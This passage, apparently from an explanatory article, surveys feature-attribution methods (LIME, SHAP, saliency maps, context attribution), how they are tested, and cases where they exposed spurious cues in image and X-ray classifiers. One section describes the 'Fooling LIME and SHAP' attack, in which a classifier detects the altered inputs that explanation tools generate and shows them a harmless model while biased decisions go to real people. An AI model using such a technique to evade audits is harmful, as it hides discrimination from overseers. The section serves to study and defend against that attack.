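C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the linear model to match the true output at both. Medium-sized subsets get little weight. With 15 words, a version that keeps one word has weight 1/15, and a version that keeps seven has weight 1/25,740. For "not bad", the linear model must output 0 for the empty input and 2 for the full one, and the best fit to the two single-word versions gives the correct values, 2 and 0. With larger inputs, the program runs only a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy.

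### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to all these methods is that the altered inputs are unlike the training data. Few photographs of dogs have a grey square over the dog's face, so when the probability falls, the cause may be that the dog is hidden or that the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar images. Changing the replacement doesn't resolve this ambiguity. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that covers the region with random pixels, which are no more natural than a grey square.

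Tabular data has the same problem. By definition, SHAP replaces missing values with ones that fit the values still present. To make this manageable, Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume that the inputs are independent and fill the gaps with values from other records. This can create impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built a classifier out of three pieces:

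1. A biased classifier that decides purely by race or, for loans, purely by gender.
2. A harmless classifier that decides by some unrelated input.
3. A detector that they trained to tell real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP produces.

If the detector classifies a record as real, the system returns the biased classifier's output, and otherwise it returns the harmless one's. Real people therefore get biased decisions, while the explanation method mostly receives harmless ones. Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), statistics on crime in US communities, and German loan applications. The table gives the results with one unrelated input as the decoy.

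| Dataset | LIME: cases where the sensitive input lost first place | SHAP: cases where the sensitive input lost first place | Decisions matching the biased classifier in the version built against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased classifier on every test record. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while its coefficient for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, and the version built to fool it had to be less biased.

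This attack shows that a clean LIME or SHAP report can't rule out bias when a model's developer has a reason to hide it. The attack was deliberate, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models hide their biases in this way. The classifiers' decisions on real records still followed race or gender closely, so a simpler check of those decisions would have exposed the bias.

### Realistic replacements

The attack fails when the detector can't distinguish altered records from real ones, so the obvious defence is to fill gaps with realistic values, for example by using a second model to predict likely words for a blank. Some developers instead train the model itself on masked inputs, so that inputs with missing parts resemble its training data.

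Replacing a removed word with realistic alternatives changes the scores. Suppose that filling the blank in "not ___" with likely words, such as "good" and "great", gives an average score of −3 instead of −1. If the other three scores stay the same, the Shapley values become 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 0.

It also needs a good model of the data. Sarpong and Commey note that it requires estimating the likely values of the missing inputs given all the others, which is hard when there are many inputs. A model that does this well may also restore the evidence the investigator wanted to remove, such as snow around a wolf.

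A less obvious drawback of filling gaps realistically is that inputs the model ignores can receive credit. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else, half of the applicants belong to each group, and each postcode is home to only one group. The average output is 0.5, so for an applicant with an output of 1, the remaining 0.5 must be divided between race and postcode. If we fill gaps independently, race gets 0.5 and postcode gets 0. If we fill them realistically, each gets 0.25, because knowing the postcode already settles the race. This may suit someone studying what information predicts the decisions, but an engineer looking for the fault would waste time on the postcode.

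### From words to sentences

Removal takes a lot of computation on long prompts. A language model may read thousands of tokens from search results before it answers, and leave-one-out needs a separate run for each token. Most methods for such prompts therefore score sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. Using larger units also weakens the objection that removal creates strange inputs, since a page with one sentence missing usually still reads normally.

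For generated text, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures how removing sentences from the prompt changes the probability of the model's original answer, or of a single statement the user selects from it. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model, much like LIME but without the closeness weights. The fitting method pushes most coefficients to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for an accurate fit.

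ContextCite's scores identify sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. This helps with debugging because if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, ContextCite can point to that sentence, while a search for supporting evidence may find nothing.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to remove large pieces of the input first, then smaller pieces within the ones that matter most, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) do in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. If the input has 100 paragraphs of ten sentences each, removing each sentence in turn takes 1,000 runs, while removing each paragraph and then each sentence in the five most influential paragraphs takes 150. But this can miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs, because removing either one changes little. *AttriBoT* (2024) also uses a smaller model in place of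 the large one, which is faster but loses some faithfulness.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of a model's answer. The network is trained once, on the model's answers to many prompts, which take 20,000 queries to collect. Explaining an answer then takes no further queries. Their version of LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

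To test the trained network, they gave the model only the selected sentences, then everything except those sentences, and measured how much better the first answer supported the original statement. On short biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.108, compared with 0.131 for LIME and −0.244 for random sentences. On Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.228, compared with 0.250 for LIME. Asking the model which sentences mattered gave 0.066 for Llama but 0.289 for Gemma, the best result on that model. The network comes close to LIME with a fraction of the queries, but it works only for the model and kind of task it was trained on.

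*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) combines removal with gradients, for investigators who have the model's weights. The method gives each part of the input a dial that runs from fully present to fully removed. It computes how the output begins to change, including second and higher derivatives, as random combinations of dials are turned. From this it estimates the effect of removing each part completely, then actually removes the few parts whose estimates are least certain. For a given accuracy, the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, provided the higher derivatives shrink fast enough. So far the evidence that they do in language models comes from a small test with 12 passages and a one-billion-parameter model. At that size, removing each passage in turn may well be faster.

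None of these methods can remove what the model already knows. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on some of the passages that later appeared in their prompts, and compared four attribution methods before and after training. Agreement between the before and after rankings of the passages was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The scores were also little help in identifying which passages the model had learned, since the best method was right 52% of the time and guessing gives 50%. A low score is still a correct leave-one-out result, because a model that has memorised a fact doesn't need the passage. But the passage may still be relevant, and a user who deletes low-scoring passages may lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

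## How can an attribution be tested, and what can it never guarantee?

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same prediction, and usually nobody knows the right scores. Researchers therefore check for properties that faithful scores ought to have, or build artificial cases in which they know the answer.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network does. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this, which they called sanity checks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

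*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) recounts that plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked much the same for a random network as for a trained one. It differs from the plain gradient only in setting negative values to zero wherever the backward pass goes through a ReLU.

Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. This can happen even in a small convolutional network with random weights, because the gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active. The same neurons are active across an even patch of sky, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern of active neurons changes at the outline of a bird, and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore traces the bird even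 though the network has learned nothing.

Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. Gradient times input is 0 at every black pixel, so for a white digit on a black background, even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map should depend on the network, but they object to the choice of test images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. If the two maps look alike, the cause may be the picture rather than the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns to detect and which images researchers test it on.

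They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the first of two groups, in this case the espresso. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso. For a random network and for one not trained on this task, the maps covered both photographs.

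This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye. Someone working with ordinary photographs of one centred object still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. A method that highlighted a new random set of pixels for every network would pass it.

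### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Another common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. A steep fall is supposed to mean that the scores were good, but as with occlusion, the network may just be failing because the altered images are unfamiliar.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the first network, since the remaining pixels still held enough information for a fairly accurate classifier.

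ROAR (short for "remove and retrain") tests an attribution method by using it to score the pixels of every training and test image, replacing the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and training a new network from scratch on the modified images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method's scores.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show the advantage of retraining. Only four of its 16 inputs were informative, and they tested a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

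On three large photo datasets, deleting the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or ordinary SmoothGrad did less damage than deleting random pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that the scores explain. Suppose a wolf classifier relies on snow, and a faithful map highlights the snow. If we delete the snow from all the training photographs, a new network can learn to recognise muzzles and do just as well. ROAR would then rate the map poorly even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that inputs can be redundant, but they argue that a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels were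 informative.

Even a large fall in accuracy may depend on the shape of the deleted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

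Blurring an attribution map makes its highlighted areas more compact, but it can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some differences were small. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such side effects.

Song and colleagues also show that a map can lose all its information about the network and still get a better score. Suppose an image has two pixels, where pixel 1 always equals the label and pixel 2 is noise. A method picks out pixel 1 for some networks and pixel 2 for others. If we change the method to always pick pixel 1, deletion always removes the only pixel that predicts the label, which is the best possible result in ROAR. But every network now gets the same map, so the changed method would fail the randomisation test.

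This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' lead may come from the shape of the regions they delete. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the ROAR scores.

### Planting the right answer

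Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar test attributions on data built so that the correct answer is known. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determines the label of each image. They train a network on these images, then check that it has learned the rule by testing it on images that differ in only one object. An attribution succeeds if more than half of its total score falls on the objects that matter under the rule.

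One study tested ten leading attribution methods on seven rules. When a single object determined the answer, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and several others succeeded on average. Plain gradients did not, although they had passed the randomisation tests.

Performance dropped when the rule involved several objects. In one such rule, the small box determines the answer if the large box is present, and the letter determines it otherwise. On rules like this, integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in the image, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from the maps. Only one method succeeded for every combination of objects, and it did so on only one of the five complex rules. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case results worsened further.

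Some of the failures are debatable. Under the rule above, an image with only the large box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. The benchmark requires the map to highlight the large box, but a map can't highlight the missing one. However, all the methods also failed on images that contain both boxes, where this problem doesn't arise.

The main limitation is that investigators know the correct attribution only for networks they have trained to follow a simple rule. A method that succeeds on such a network may still fail on a larger one whose rules are unknown. Failure is more informative, because a method that fails on white shapes against a black background is unlikely to do better on real photographs.

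### Keeping words by chance

Damaged inputs are also a problem in tests for language models. Two recent measures try to reduce it by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. If a word scores 0.8, the program keeps its vector 80% of the time and replaces it with zeros otherwise. Soft-NS measures how close the model's output stays to the original when high-scoring words tend to remain. Soft-NC does the reverse, measuring how far the output moves when high-scoring words tend to be removed.

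Huang and Chan found that this favors methods with high scores overall. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. The random scores kept more of the review, so it isn't surprising that the output stayed closer to the original.

Their correction raises every score s to a power α, and chooses α separately for each method and text so that the average comes out at the same target π:

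(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose a text has two words and only the first matters. Method A scores them 0.81 and 0.09, so it keeps 0.9 words on average. Method B scores both 0.6, so it keeps 1.2. To reach a target average score of 0.6, method A's scores must be raised to the power α = ½, which gives 0.9 and 0.3. Method B's scores already meet the target. Both methods now keep 1.2 words on average, but method A keeps the important word 90% of the time and method B only 60%. The correction never changes how the words rank, because the power is always positive.

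After Huang and Chan applied this correction over a range of targets and five datasets, random scores ranked last on Soft-NS for both language models they tested. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had ranked first on the film reviews before the correction. Afterwards it ranked seventh of nine on average, although it was still first on Soft-NC.

Controlling the number of words makes the comparison fairer, but on Soft-NC, random scores still beat or tied three of the eight real methods for each model. Most methods had an advantage over random scores only when the program kept more than half of the words. A sentence in which some vectors are zero is also still an unnatural input.

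### When methods agree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. It's tempting to settle the matter by a vote and trust whatever most methods highlight. But methods can disagree because they answer different questions, as leave-one-out and Shapley values did for "not bad". They can also agree because they do the same arithmetic. In a linear model with weight w for an input x and a baseline b, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times the difference from the baseline all give

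score = w · (x − b)

Three identical maps are then no better evidence than one.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared agreement between attribution methods with measured effects inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that rewrites the activations of one layer as 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. SHAP and the other methods then scored each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction.

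To measure a feature's actual effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased its activation inside GPT-2 at the last token of a sentence and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". They tested 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and these effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

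| Probe | Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP (identical to the two gradient methods) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times difference from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

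With the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. SHAP had some success at finding features with large effects, but none of its correlations with the direction of effects differed significantly from zero.

Averaging probably explains much of the near-zero result for direction with the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP scores over 2,000 test sentences. For a linear probe, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in the background (baseline) sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. For example, suppose a feature has a positive weight, meaning that the probe treats it as a sign of praise. If its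 mean activation is 0.20 in the background sentences and 0.19 in the test sentences, its average score is negative.

Scores for individual sentences did better on direction than averages did. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off one at a time in 100 sentences. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's correlation with direction was −0.31 using the averages and 0.14, which is still low, using the scores for that sentence.

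The test also measures the difference between the probe and GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise praise even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this set-up because people who score features usually want to learn about the language model, not the probe.

Finally, they edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a feature affected by the edit got a higher score than an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that expressed sentiment, the figure was 52%, about the same as guessing. Attribution was therefore much better at finding evidence that was present than at detecting its removal. They suggest that this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

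### Same score, opposite behaviour

A positive SHAP or integrated gradients score, even one computed perfectly, doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would increase the output, though people often read positive scores that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference isn't valid in general.

One input is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and take three models that are also defined for inputs above 1:

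- Model A rises steadily: f(x) = x.
- Model B rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls: f(x) = 4x up to 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that.
- Model C falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then rises: f(x) = 1 − x up to 0.5, and x after that.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

When a model has only one input, completeness makes that input's score equal to the whole change in output from the baseline. The input scores 1 in both model A and model B, but a small increase in it raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Model C behaves exactly like A near the input, but its input scores 0.

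Now suppose a user sees a score of 1 and has to say whether increasing the input would raise the output. If the user answers "yes" with probability p, the answer is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to any question about how the output responds when one input changes within a chosen distance of its actual value. It applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore place a one-input example like the one above inside a larger model without changing the score.

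There are two further conditions:

- The input can vary on both sides of its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. In the example, 0 is well outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in the chosen way near the actual input and bend freely elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

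Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model with both. So if a user relies on the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has, the worst-case chances of being right for each behaviour can't add up to more than 1.

This describes the worst case, and real training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing an input by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests used single pixels, so they don't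 show how well a map identifies a whole region such as the snow.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The scores still correctly account for the difference in output between the baseline and the input, a rise of 1 in both models A and B. Someone who wants to divide up this difference can still use SHAP or integrated gradients. In a linear model, these methods also show which way the output will move, once the user takes the baseline into account.

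Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At x = 1 the slope is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so the gradient distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. How small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

For larger changes, the investigator can simply make them and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. If it departs from its usual value by ε somewhere within a range of length δ, that bump must be at least about 2ε/L wide, so a random point in the range lands on it with probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). With n random points, the chance of detecting the bump is

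1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and a model that ignores the input never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change in output of 0.01, each point has a 40% chance of landing on the bump, so five runs find it 92% of the time. A limit on steepness doesn't rescue SHAP or integrated gradients, because the theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a comparable search for a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs. An investigator who suspects a cue can avoid most of that search by comparing photographs with and without it.

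## Have saliency maps found real bugs, and do they reveal unexpected ones?

Once somebody suspects that a model relies on a cue, they can easily test this by comparing photographs with and without it. Saliency maps would therefore be most useful for revealing cues that nobody suspected. They have done this in a few well-documented cases, but in controlled tests they have mostly helped people who already knew what to look for.

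Researchers often call a model that relies on a spurious cue a "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse called Hans that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reacting to the facial expressions of the people asking them.

### The tag on the horse pictures

One of the best-known discoveries comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that computes statistics over small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately in the test photographs. The team then made saliency maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation,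 which passes the output score back to the pixels.

The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and the tags were distinctive of horse pictures. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

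Two edits confirmed the suspicion. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This was a discovery, because no one had noticed the tags until the maps highlighted them.

### Grouping maps to find unusual ones

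Someone still had to look at the right maps. For large collections, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another, and use spectral clustering to find groups.
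4. Show a person the groups that stand out.

Spectral clustering links similar maps and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Suppose six maps form two groups of three, with links of strength 1 inside each group and none between the groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the number of zeros equals the number of groups. With real maps the first few eigenvalues are small rather than zero, so the analyst looks for a large gap and counts the eigenvalues before it.

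SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horses. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a bug in the neural network, which accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of other photographs. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for an aeroplane. When the team changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. They had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the problem. This case is probably the best evidence that maps can reveal a bug nobody expected, although a computer had to sort the maps.

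### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues built the bug in their husky and wolf study on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network, then tested it on 60 further photographs. The classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

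Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from an image classifier. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
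|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations almost certainly helped, but nearly half of the students had already thought of snow from the predictions alone. No group got a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to think. The study shows that trained people can recognise a simple planted flaw in a classifier built from 20 photographs, though people sometimes retell it as the discovery of a flaw in Inception.

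### Pneumonia and the hospital's own marks

Medical X-rays provide more serious cases. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network only for testing. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran a similar study on COVID-19.

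Both teams measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Network | AUC on new X-rays from the training sources | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, trained at NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Pneumonia, trained at Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
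| Pneumonia, trained at both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |
| COVID-19, two different training sets | above 0.99 for both | 0.70 and 0.76 |

The network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A network can rank the combined X-rays well by recognising which hospital each came from.

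Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. In the combined data, about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from the NIH. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases, both come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half correct. The rule therefore has an AUC of about 0.86, even though it uses no information about the patient's lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

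They then trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. In their maps of this network, an average of 36 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially influential, and some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place next to the patient to mark left or right. Because the maps explain the second network, they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token.

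The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that didn't use saliency maps. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
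| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. It did better at home and worse in Indiana when the rates differed. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between home and Indiana was large in every case with unequal rates.

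Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. By looking at the X-rays themselves, the researchers found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

### COVID-19 and the edges of the image

DeGrave and colleagues collected training data the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The negative X-rays came from the NIH, and the 408 positive ones came from an online collection of images, many of them cropped from scientific papers. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. They also built a second training set from hospitals in one region of Spain, expecting fewer spurious cues, but the network trained on it also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the drop from above 0.99 to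 about 0.75 removed roughly half of the advantage over guessing.

The team suspected from the start that such data would encourage shortcuts, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked. The lower accuracy at other hospitals then gave strong evidence that something was wrong. The saliency maps came later and pointed to specific possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the patient's shoulders.

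The team also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. These changes agreed with the maps and showed more directly how the two groups of images differed.

The team then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the raw score that the network converts to a probability. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still means a probability of almost 99%. The marker therefore had a large effect, but the network also used other evidence.

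Replacing any part of an image might disturb a network, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised an image's score from −11.24 to −4.77. This was far more than most random patches raised it, although the network would still have called the image negative.

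Saliency maps are weaker evidence without such edits. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight the lower lungs, but also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. It describes these only as possible signs of a shortcut, which is right, because a tube may lie across a part of the lung that the network uses.

### Tests with planted bugs

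Published successes can't show how often saliency maps miss bugs, because researchers can't report bugs they never found. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) noted in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. Researchers therefore plant bugs themselves to measure how well the maps work.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs in the training data, the network and the test inputs. For the first bug, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background.

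The maps did highlight the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background, with the object's area cut out. They scored the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Across 15 methods, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

This test is lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a simple reference map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that had done best when Hooker and colleagues deleted pixels and retrained, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. So even with a planted bug, a method's success depends on which map is treated as correct.

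The other bugs were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The team gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. For each mislabelled image, they compared its map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99. This makes sense, because a network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still use the pixels of the bird.
- **Damaged weights.** They repeated the earlier test with random weights, and found that several relatives of guided backpropagation fail it too.
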